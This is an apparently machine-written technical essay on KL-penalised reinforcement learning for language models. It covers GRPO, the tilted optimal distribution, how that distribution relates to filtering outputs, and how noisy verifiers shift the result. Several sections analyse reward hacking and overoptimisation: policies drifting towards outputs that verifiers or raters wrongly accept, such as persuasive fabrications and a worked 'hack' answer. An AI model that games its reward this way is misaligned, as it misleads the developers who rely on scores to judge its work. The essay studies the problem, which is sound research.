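# KL-penalised reinforcement learning on noisy proxy rewards, its relation to filtering, and its real effects

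## Models as distributions, proxy rewards and the KL penalty

KL-penalised reinforcement learning adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. Developers let the model write outputs, score each one with a reward, and update the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers first used the method on a large scale to fit chat models to human preferences, and they now also train models on mathematics and programming this way, sometimes without the penalty.

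In the idealised case where the reward always passes or always fails a given output and the KL penalty is weak, the best possible trained model is almost the starting model with its failing outputs removed. Real rewards contain errors, some of them random, and the outcome of training depends heavily on which outputs those errors favour.

### Raising the probability of outputs that score well

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for most purposes we can treat the model as a probability distribution over complete outputs. For a fixed prompt, π(y) is the probability that the model π produces the output y. There are far too many possible outputs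 to list, so developers work with samples from the distribution.

Training involves two such distributions. The reference model, π0, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The policy, π, is the model being trained, and it starts out identical to π0.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many recent recipes, the developer draws a group of outputs from the policy for each question, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. An update then raises the probability of the tokens in above-average outputs and lowers it in the others. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, the group has 16 outputs. If 4 of the 16 pass, those 4 gain probability and the other 12 lose it. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score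 equals the average and the question contributes nothing to the update. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement learning therefore cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer.

### Where the reward comes from

The older source of reward is human preference. Annotators pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and developers fit a second neural network, the reward model, to their choices. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as perhaps the most widely adopted form. In this model, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))), where r is the reward, so an output that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time.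 The policy then trains against the fitted scores, because asking people to judge every sample would cost too much.

The fitted score is a fairly loose proxy for what people want. Developers estimate it from a finite number of comparisons, and people differ in what they like. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists agreement rates from early studies of the method. Two annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one study and 72% in another, and annotators agreed with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. Even a reward model that reproduced its training labels perfectly would reflect that disagreement.

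The other common source of reward is a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects an output. Examples are a test suite that runs generated code and a script that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known answer. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest version, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A verifier is closer to what the designers care about, but it is still a proxy. A test suite covers only the inputs its writers included. An answer checker ignores the reasoning, so it passes a muddled derivation that reaches the right number. Such checkers also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a model rechecks every answer that the written rules reject. The hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the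 rules alone did, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. Developers also choose problems to suit the checker. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and proofs, and the *DAPO* team had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer became an integer, which a script can compare without parsing formulas.

The proxy reward r(y) is the score that training uses for an output y. The true value V(y) is how good the output's actual effect is by the designers' own standard, and nobody can compute it directly. If the verifier is partly random, the pass probability p(y) is the chance that it accepts y. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts.

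### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

A score can differ from the true value because of two kinds of error, which behave very differently in training. Fresh noise is error that the scorer draws anew each time. For example, a language model that grades the same essay twice, with some randomness in its sampling, may pass it once and fail it once. Fixed error is error that a given output receives every time. For example, a program that breaks on leap years will pass a test suite without a leap year in it on every run.

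Averaging repeated scores separates fresh noise from fixed error. If the grader accepts a worthless essay in 3 runs out of 10, the variation between runs is fresh noise, which shrinks as more runs are averaged. The fixed error that remains is the difference between the grader's pass probability of 0.3 and the 0 that a perfect grader would give.

Researchers do not always use the word "noise" in this sense. *DAPO* uses "reward noise" for the error introduced by penalising every output cut off at the length limit, even when its reasoning was sound. A given cut-off output gets the same penalty each time, so this is fixed error. Excluding these outputs from training raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36.

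### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Suppose a call centre starts paying its staff by the number of calls they close per hour. For a few weeks everybody gains, because staff look things up faster and chat less, and callers wait less. Then somebody discovers that hanging up on a difficult caller also counts as closing the call. The number of closed calls keeps rising, but fewer callers get help.

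Hanging up is an example of reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in a way that does not deliver the true value. Overoptimisation begins after staff discover the trick, when the proxy reward still rises but the true value falls. In the early weeks the proxy was a decent guide because staff still behaved roughly as they always had. Researchers have measured the same rise and fall in language models. The KL penalty is like a manager's rule that calls must go more or less as they went last year, which might limit the damage but would also give up some of the real gains.

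### Measuring drift with KL divergence

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, over outputs drawn from the policy:

KL(π‖π0) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y) / π0(y) ) ]

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For example, a prompt might have only two possible outputs, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. If training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero if the policy is unchanged and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, if the policy always produces A.

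The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them in the example, so that the average runs over the reference model's outputs, gives 0.51 nats for the 0.9/0.1 policy. The version in the formula heavily penalises outputs that the policy now produces often and the reference model almost never produced. Moving all the probability onto an output that had one chance in a million gives a divergence of ln(1,000,000), about 13.8 nats, and the divergence is infinite if the policy can produce an output that was impossible under π0.

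The KL divergence between two models over whole sequences is the expected sum of their divergences at each token (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over a thousand-token answer.

### The objective

KL-penalised training looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

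E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π0)

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty. The weight β is a positive number that the developer chooses, and it sets the price of drift: how much extra reward one nat has to bring in to be worth it. In the example with two outputs, let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The objective then has these values:

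| β | Stay at 0.5/0.5 | Move to 0.9/0.1 | Always produce A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

At β = 2, the original policy scores higher than both alternatives in the table. At β = 0.5, the middle policy scores highest, and at β = 0.1, the penalty for drift is so small that always producing A scores highest.

Korbak and colleagues also rewrite the objective as an ordinary reward minus a penalty on each output, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y)). The penalty is about 2.3β for an output that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model π0. For an output that has become less likely, the penalty is negative and so adds to the reward. The policy that maximises this objective is the reference model with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled, known as the tilted distribution.

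### What the penalty is for

One stated purpose of the KL penalty is to preserve the fluency and variety of the original model. Korbak and colleagues point out that, without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or spreads it over several outputs if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and they cite signs of it, such as repetition and loss of fluency, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They write that nobody would want a model that can produce only one text, even if the reward r captured human preferences perfectly.

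The KL penalty is also meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Developers typically fit a reward model to outputs sampled from the reference model or something close to it, so its scores are most reliable on similar text. Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation changes which outputs the policy produces, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. They also have reservations about the penalty, because tying the policy to its starting point prevents good changes along with bad ones and doesn't correct the proxy's errors.

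Liu and colleagues argue for dropping the penalty on the basis of this second purpose. They say that a rule-based verifier is not learned from samples of π0, so it does not lose accuracy when the policy moves away, and the penalty is unnecessary. Their reasoning seems right about reward models but too hasty about verifiers. A gap in a test suite does not change as the policy moves, but it may do much more harm if the policy drifts towards code that exploits it, which the reference model seldom writes. The argument also does not address the first purpose.

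### Who still uses it

Some recipes published in 2025 and 2026 keep the KL term and others drop it. *DAPO* drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began, so a restraint on drift is unnecessary. Its developers did see answers to some questions become nearly identical, and they addressed this by loosening the limit on how fast rare tokens can gain probability. Liu and colleagues set β to zero, which saves the memory and computation that a second model would need. Hu and colleagues compared runs of a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. The run with neither had the best average on three mathematics and science benchmarks. That is decent evidence about accuracy, but accuracy on a single attempt reveals little about variety, or about errors that the benchmarks share with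 the training reward.

*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in omitting the KL term. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the term in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0.0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the policy and the reference model together did not fit into the memory of two GPUs.

GRPO and its relatives still usually clip each update, which removes the incentive to move the policy far from the snapshot that generated the latest batch of outputs. But clipping does not limit the total distance from π0, because hundreds of small updates can add up to a large change.

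By contrast, *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), on models that act over many turns, describes a KL term against a reference policy as a typical addition to GRPO. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, keeps one with a weight of 0.1, expressly to prevent over-optimisation. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a weight of 0.001 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. It also reports small controlled experiments in which GRPO without a penalty collapsed when reward came only at the end, with the error rate rising as training went on. The models in those experiments were trained from scratch and had no reference model, so the penalty was measured against the latest snapshot. The results therefore support using a KL term to stabilise training more than using one to keep the policy close to π0. The weights are hard to compare across recipes,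 because the effect of a β of 0.1 depends on whether rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

The most informative report from a large developer is probably *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in its objective and found that the useful strength varies by domain, with mathematics doing better under a weak penalty or none. Its next report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also uses KL divergence to merge models. The company trains separate specialists with GRPO, then trains one model to minimise its divergence from them, which pulls the model towards the specialists rather than back to its starting point.

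Training may not apply the KL penalty even when the formula includes it. Developers estimate the divergence from samples, and Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects then differentiate the estimate in a way that gives the wrong update. With the simplest estimate, the penalty's contribution to the update averages to zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. With the lower-variance estimate popular in GRPO code, the update follows the divergence with the two models swapped, so training moves toward a policy other than the tilted distribution. DeepSeek corrected a related bias in its own estimator in V3.2.

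## The optimum of KL-penalised training and its relation to filtering

A short proof shows that a training run would end at the tilted distribution if it maximised the KL-penalised objective exactly and the policy could be any distribution over outputs. For a pass/fail reward, the proof also shows how close training comes to the much simpler procedure of sampling from the reference model and discarding whatever fails.

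### Deriving the tilted distribution

For a single prompt, call the objective J(π) and write it, as before, with the penalty charged to each output:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π0(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y) / (π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

This would be −β times a KL divergence, except that the quantities π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over all outputs. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted distribution π*:

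π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, and its score is β log Z. This holds when β is positive and Z is finite, and Z is finite whenever the rewards have an upper limit.

The identity also ranks every other policy. Dymetman (2026) stresses in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, of any two policies, the one with the smaller KL divergence from π* is always better under this objective. KL-penalised training is therefore a way of matching a target distribution, even though its formula looks like reward maximisation with a penalty added.

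In the earlier example, outputs A and B each had a probability of 0.5 and earned rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the reward multiplies A's weight by e², about 7.4, and leaves B's weight unchanged, so π* produces A 88% of the time. At β = 2, π* produces A 62% of the time. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty is then 0.56, slightly better than the 0.50 from keeping the original probabilities.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

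π*(y) / π*(y′) = ( π0(y) / π0(y′) ) · exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β )

Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 points to every score doesn't change the optimal policy. Two outputs with the same score keep the relative odds they had under the reference model π0, whatever the value of β. An output with zero probability under π0 stays at zero (*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning).

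### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as the result of a Bayesian update. In Bayesian inference, you start with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by a factor for how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and rescale so the probabilities sum to one. Here the hypotheses are outputs. The reference model π0 is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the factor for fit, and π* is the posterior, the distribution after the update.

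Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Statisticians often have the same problem, and one standard solution is variational inference. They choose a family of manageable distributions and search it for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. Maximising J(π) over the policies that a neural network can represent is a search of this kind.

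Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit is separating two steps. Developers first choose a target distribution, then a method for approximating it. Either step can cause a bad result, and it helps to know which one did. The method doesn't have to involve training. If the target is a chatbot that never swears but otherwise talks as before, developers can discard every sample that contains a swear word and draw another.

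They also argue that the method succeeds because it matches distributions, rather than because it is reinforcement learning. Reward maximisation without the penalty degenerates. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction and is not reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of the penalised method. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), develops the point and treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains against a reward fitted to human judgements, as a special case of distribution matching.

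The Bayesian reading explains well why the penalty has the form it has, but it gives no reason to trust the posterior. Under Bayes' rule, errors in the evidence, here the reward, lead to errors in the posterior. Korbak and colleagues themselves write that a reward model is always a proxy, which trained models can exploit.

In ordinary inference, the data determine how strong the evidence is, but in KL-penalised training the developer sets that strength by choosing β. Halving β squares the factor exp(r(y)/β), just as a second, independent piece of evidence would if it agreed perfectly with the first. But halving β adds no new evidence, and it also doubles the weight of any error in the score.

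*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward, which makes the Bayesian reading literally true. If a rater puts the probability that an answer is correct at 0.8 and β = 1, the evidence factor is 0.8, and π* is the reference model updated on correctness as this rater judges it. With β = 0.5 the factor is 0.64, as if two raters had independently said 0.8. Where such estimates are not available, the paper recommends at least bounding the reward. If scores run from 0 to R, no output can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model.

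Korbak and colleagues concede that a developer might want only the single best translation or summary, not a posterior distribution over outputs. They answer that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. They also acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β and doesn't explain why, in RLHF experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tilted distribution does give a square-root law if rewards follow a normal distribution under π0, but that law compares optima at different values of β, while the experiments measured reward and KL divergence over the course of a training run.

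### A pass/fail reward and the filtered distribution

Now let the reward be 1 for outputs that the verifier accepts and 0 for the rest, and let the verifier always give the same verdict on the same output. Write s₀ for the reference model's pass rate. The filtered distribution f is the reference model restricted to passing outputs:

f(y) = π0(y) / s₀ if y passes, and 0 if it fails

Anyone with access to the reference model can sample from f by drawing outputs until one passes, which takes 1/s₀ draws on average.

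Dymetman gives a small example with five possible outputs, whose probabilities under the reference model are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three pass the filter, so s₀ is 0.5. Filtering doubles their probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 and sets the other two to zero. The second output is 2.2 times as likely as the first both before and after filtering.

Average reward alone does not favour this distribution, because a policy that always produces the first output also passes every time, as does every other mixture of the three. Dymetman describes the objective without a penalty as completely flat over this infinite set of policies.

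The KL penalty breaks the tie. On passing outputs π0(y) equals s₀ · f(y), and substituting this into the divergence of any policy that always passes gives

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖f) + ln(1/s₀)

The last term is the same for all such policies, so f is the fully passing distribution with the smallest divergence from the reference model π0. In the five-output example, filtering gives a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, whereas always producing the first output gives ln 10, about 2.30 nats.

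In this setting, tilting multiplies the reference model's weight on every passing output by exp(1/β) and leaves its weight on every failing output unchanged. If the tilted distribution π* has pass rate s, it draws from f with probability s and from the reference model's failures with probability 1 − s. Lowering β only raises s, leaving the proportions among passing outputs unchanged. As β approaches 0, s approaches 1 and π* approaches f.

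Dymetman proves this convergence in three senses. The probability of each output converges, and both the total variation distance and the divergence KL(f‖π*) go to zero. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. For the mixture, this distance equals 1 − s and the divergence equals ln(1/s). At a pass rate of 90%, the distance is 0.1 and the divergence is about 0.11 nats.

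The divergence in the other order, KL(π*‖f), is infinite for every positive β. It averages log(π*(y)/f(y)) over outputs drawn from π*, and some of those outputs fail. The policy gives these failures positive probability and f gives them zero, so the logarithm is infinite, and so is the average, however rare the failures are.

This infinity hardly matters to someone reading the outputs, because a policy that fails once in a billion draws looks just like a filter. It does matter for the design of training methods. Training directly for a small KL(π‖f), without β, would not work because language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability. Every candidate policy, good or bad, would therefore score infinity. KL(f‖π) does not have this problem, and Dymetman recommends it as a usable objective.

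It also matters that β approaches zero without reaching it. At exactly zero, the setting Liu and colleagues chose, the objective is flat again and f is only one of its many maxima, so the starting point and the details of the updates decide which passing policy a run ends up with. For any fixed rival, however, f scores higher when β is positive and small enough.

### Pass rates, β and the cost in nats

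With a pass/fail reward, the pass rate of the tilted distribution is

s = s₀ · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − s₀ + s₀ · exp(1/β) )

The relation is easier to see in odds, meaning the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. The tilt multiplies the odds by exp(1/β). Solving for β gives the penalty weight that produces a chosen pass rate:

1/β = ln( s / (1 − s) ) + ln( (1 − s₀) / s₀ )

The divergence from the reference model depends only on the two pass rates:

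KL(π*‖π0) = s · ln( s / s₀ ) + (1 − s) · ln( (1 − s) / (1 − s₀) )

Take a reference model that passes 10% of the time, and suppose the developer wants 90%. The odds have to go from 1 to 9 against passing to 9 to 1 in favour, which is a factor of 81. The logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so β has to be 1/4.39, or about 0.23. The cost is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. Other targets for the same model work out as follows:

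| Pass rate of π* | β | KL divergence from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no reward effect (β infinite) | 0 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.228 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 0.147 | 2.22 |
| 99.9% | 0.110 | 2.29 |
| 100% (filtering) | limit as β goes to 0 | 2.30 |

The KL divergence is at most ln(1/s₀), which here is ln 10. Once the model passes 99% of the time, removing nearly all the remaining failures adds less than 0.1 nats.

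The β needed to reach a given pass rate depends on the model's starting pass rate, s₀. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and about 0.455 for one that starts at 50%, while a model that already passes 90% of the time needs no reward. He concludes that developers would do better to choose a target pass rate, estimate s₀ from a batch of samples and compute β from the two.

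The same thing happens within a single training run, because questions differ in difficulty. A β that raises one question's pass rate from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of passing by 81 on every question. A pass rate of 50% rises to about 99%, 1% rises to 45%, and 0.1% rises to only about 7.5%. At this β, the ideal policy is nearly a filter on easy questions but still mostly fails hard ones. This difference disappears when β is much smaller. At β = 0.001, which *Target Policy Optimization* used for school mathematics, a pass/fail reward would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to make the ideal policy nearly a filter on any question the reference model could answer in practice.

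### Graded rewards

Most reward models give a score on a scale, and then a small β has a very different effect. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all of them acceptable. A plain answer scores 0.8, a polished answer scores 0.9, and an odd answer that happens to suit the reward model scores 1.0. The tilted distribution gives them these probabilities:

| β | Plain (0.8) | Polished (0.9) | Odd (1.0) |
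|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 61% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 21% | 79% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

If the developer instead counted every score above 0.75 as a pass, all three answers would earn the same reward, and the policy's probabilities for them would stay at 60%, 39% and 1% for every β.

In both cases the limit is the reference model restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. With a pass/fail reward, these are all the acceptable outputs, but with a finely graded reward there is usually only one, or a handful. The limit then excludes an output that scores 0.99 when the best scores 1.0, just as it excludes a useless one. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the general result that the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward responses the reference model can produce. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*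 (2023) illustrates the effect with a reference distribution that has several peaks, and finds that shrinking the penalty increases reward but preserves less of that structure.

A threshold on the score avoids this concentration but discards the differences in score among the answers that pass. That seems worthwhile if the reward is wrong mainly at the very top of its range.

### The debate over whether training is "just" filtering

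Buck (2022) wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, a December post on the AI Alignment Forum, that RLHF did not seem worse than prompting or filtering as a way of making a model useful. Commenters argued at length about how the methods compare.

The commenter davidad objected that reinforcement learning and filtering respond differently to human raters' systematic mistakes, such as preferring a well-argued fabrication to an honest "I don't know". In ordinary text, davidad argued, the features that impress raters tend to occur together with the features that matter, such as consistency with known facts. Reinforcement learning rewards only the impressive features, so it pushes the model to produce them without the others. Filtering selects from the outputs of an unchanged model, in which the two kinds of features still tend to occur together.

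Buck accepted the first two steps but doubted the others. He replied that training with a KL penalty ends at the reference distribution multiplied by a factor that favours what the overseer likes. He saw no reason why this should break the link more than picking the best of several samples does.

For the optimum, the ratio formula supports Buck on this point. Among outputs with the same score, π* keeps the proportions of the reference model, π0. If 30% of the answers that score 0.9 are fabrications under π0, then 30% are under π* as well. Filtering by score also keeps these proportions. Neither procedure changes how reliable a given score is, and they differ only in how much probability they assign to each score.

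Both the tilted policy and filtering can still do harm by raising the share of false positives. Suppose 10% of the reference model's outputs pass, and a fifth of those are false positives. False positives then make up 2% of the reference model's outputs, 18% of the tilted policy's outputs at a 90% pass rate, and 20% of the outputs that pass the filter.

Buck later clarified that he did not think the two procedures were the same, only that nobody can tell which gives worse results at a given level of reward without knowing how the overseer's score and the true value vary together. LawrenceC, another commenter, gave an example in which filtering does much better. A million normal sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. A filter that accepts rewards above 99 lets through about 10,000 normal sentences and the adversarial one,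 so the adversarial sentence appears about once in 10,000 draws. LawrenceC wrote that it is very hard to find a KL penalty weight that does not produce the adversarial sentence repeatedly.

If all the sentences start out equally likely, β has to exceed about 7,200 to keep the adversarial sentence below half of the output. At that weight, training makes the best normal sentence only about 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the reward has almost no effect on which normal sentences the model produces. Capping the reward at 100 would remove the problem, and LawrenceC allowed for such a fix.

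After learning that RLHF systems penalised divergence from the original model, davidad agreed that minimising this divergence while always exceeding a reward threshold would amount to filtering. He doubted that training could reach that optimum, because he expected the policy to collapse onto a few outputs before the penalty took effect. LawrenceC suggested a larger penalty, and added that filtering on a proxy has the same weakness if the proxy is wrong.

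Other commenters looked for models in which training does break the link. Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, imagined a model that blends three components. The first produces text that is both true and persuasive, the second text that is only true, and the third text that is only persuasive. Picking the most persuasive samples from a fixed blend also raises average truthfulness, because the first component contributes to both. But reinforcement learning can change the blend, and if the third component persuades best, training puts all the weight on it and average truthfulness falls to zero.

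Paul Christiano replied that this model cannot represent the distribution that filtering produces. He argued that, with a KL penalty, such a mismatch can arise only from a limit like this on the model's abilities. Marks had already noticed the limitation and did not give the example much weight. Erik Jenner made a similar point with two correlated quantities, a score and a quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples will probably also yield high quality, whereas an update that raises only the average score leaves quality unchanged. The tilted distribution would raise both, because it keeps the quality that goes with each score. These examples are therefore objections to policies that fall short of the optimum, and experiments are needed to determine how often real training produces such policies.

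Filtering is also limited by how many samples a developer can draw. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences more than 30 nats away from the reference model. Getting that far by sampling would take about e³⁰ draws, or ten trillion. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer partly because in practice nobody can filter hard enough to match a trained model's scores.

A week after Buck's post, Charlie Steiner defended conditioning in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* (2022). His method differs from filtering in that developers put human ratings at the front of training texts, train the model to predict the result, and then prompt it with a high rating. He argued mainly that conditioning preserves the variety of a model's outputs, whereas RLHF with a weak KL penalty tends to remove it. He also argued that developers can avoid the extreme outputs that exploit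 raters' biases by asking for a high rating that people regularly achieve. He admitted that conditioning makes the prediction problem harder, tends to hurt performance, and still allows some exploitation, which grows with the rating requested. Both advantages hold when the reward is a graded score and β is small. With a pass/fail reward, the tilted distribution already keeps the variety among passing outputs, and there is no extreme score to seek.

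Even if training amounts to conditioning, developers may not know what they have conditioned on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* contrasts two rewards for a model that generates camera images. A reward of 1 whenever a cat is in the frame corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there, but it is less clear what condition corresponds to a reward for how beautiful people find the image. The trained model might produce images of a more beautiful world, images that suit a particular rater's tastes, or images that a flatterer would show that rater, and all of these could earn the same reward.

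## What changes when the reward is random

KL-penalised training and filtering approach the same distribution if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output. If the verdict can vary between runs, as when a test suite with a tight time limit sometimes fails a correct program because the server is busy, the two generally approach different distributions, however small β is.

### Only the mean score affects the optimum

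Write the reward as r(y, ε), where ε stands for the scorer's coin tosses, which it makes anew each time. The policy produces its output before the tosses happen and cannot influence them. The expected reward is an average over outputs and tosses, so we can average over the tosses first:

E_{y∼π} E_ε[ r(y, ε) ] = E_{y∼π}[ m(y) ]

Here m(y) is the mean score of y over many scorings. The KL penalty doesn't contain the reward, so fresh noise enters the objective only through m(y). The optimum is the same as if the scorer gave every output its mean score every time. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean score is the pass probability p(y), and the tilted distribution is

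π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp( p(y) / β )

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to sum to 1.

The variance of the scores doesn't affect the factor. An output that always earns 0.5 gets the same factor as one that earns 0 or 1 on a fair coin toss. Variance makes training harder, because each update relies on a small number of scores, but it doesn't change the optimal policy.

A random pass/fail reward therefore behaves like a graded reward, with the pass probabilities as the grades. Suppose two proofs are equally correct, but a grader accepts one 95% of the time and the other 90%. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the first proof rather than the second by e⁵, about 148. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest pass probability.

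### What a random filter does

Now suppose a developer draws an output from the reference model, runs the verifier once, and keeps the output if it passes. The chance of drawing y and then keeping it is π0(y) · p(y), so the filtered distribution is

f(y) ∝ π0(y) · p(y)

Filtering multiplies the odds of output y relative to output y′ by the ratio p(y)/p(y′), while KL-penalised training multiplies them by exp((p(y) − p(y′))/β), which depends on the difference.

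Two verifiers can give the same optimum under KL-penalised training but very different results under filtering. Suppose the reference model is correct 10% of the time. A strict verifier accepts 30% of correct outputs and no wrong ones, and a lax verifier accepts all correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones. Training has the same optimum with either, because the acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs differ by 0.3 in both cases. At β = 0.1, that optimum is correct 69% of the time. After one round of filtering, all the outputs the strict verifier accepts are correct, compared with only 14% of those the lax verifier accepts.

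If the developer requires k independent passes, the probability of keeping y falls to p(y)^k:

f_k(y) ∝ π0(y) · p(y)^k

With a deterministic verifier, p(y) is 0 or 1, so p(y)^k equals p(y) and repeating the filter has no further effect. When the verifier is random, each repeat shifts the distribution further towards outputs that pass reliably.

Training can reproduce either kind of filter if the developer changes the reward. A reward of β · log p(y) gives the factor exp(log p(y)) = p(y), so the optimum matches a single pass. A reward of log p(y) gives the factor p(y)^(1/β), so setting β = 1/k matches k passes. The logarithmic reward suggested in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is the case with β = 1.

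This is difficult because a verifier returns a pass or a fail, not a probability. If a pass is 1 and a fail is 0, the logarithm of a single result is either 0 or minus infinity. The developer would therefore have to estimate p(y) by scoring each output repeatedly, and decide how to handle outputs that never pass in the sample.

For outputs that almost always pass, log p is close to p − 1, so filtering k times has nearly the same effect as ordinary training with β = 1/k. The two differ most for outputs that rarely pass. Filtering ten times reduces the probability of an output with p = 0.1 by a factor of ten billion relative to one that always passes, whereas training at β = 0.1 reduces it by a factor of about 8,100.

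### An honest answer, a hack and a poor answer

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. The reference model produces an honest answer with probability 0.30, a hack with probability 0.02, and a poor answer with probability 0.68. The hack is a wrong answer written in a style that the verifier tends to accept, and the poor answer is plainly wrong. The verifier accepts the honest answer 80% of the time, the hack 95% of the time, and the poor answer 10% of the time. Only the honest answer has any true value.

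One pass through the filter gives weights of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.240, 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 and 0.68 × 0.10 = 0.068. They sum to 0.327, so the honest answer's share is 0.240/0.327, or 73%. The same calculation for other procedures gives these shares:

| Procedure | Honest | Hack | Poor | Average pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 2% | 68% | 33% |
| Filter, 1 pass | 73% | 6% | 21% | 66% |
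| Filter, 3 passes | 90% | 10% | 0.4% | 81% |
| Filter, 16 passes | 49% | 51% | under 0.1% | 88% |
| Training, β = 1 | 45% | 4% | 51% | 45% |
| Training, β = 0.2 | 83% | 12% | 6% | 78% |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 77% | 23% | 0.2% | 83% |
| Training, β = 0.05 | 43% | 57% | under 0.1% | 89% |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.2 helps because it removes poor answers. Below about 0.17, few poor answers are left, and lowering β further mainly replaces honest answers with hacks. The hack becomes more likely than the honest answer when β falls below about 0.055, because exp(0.15/β) then exceeds 15, the ratio of the honest answer's probability to the hack's under the reference model. The average pass probability keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

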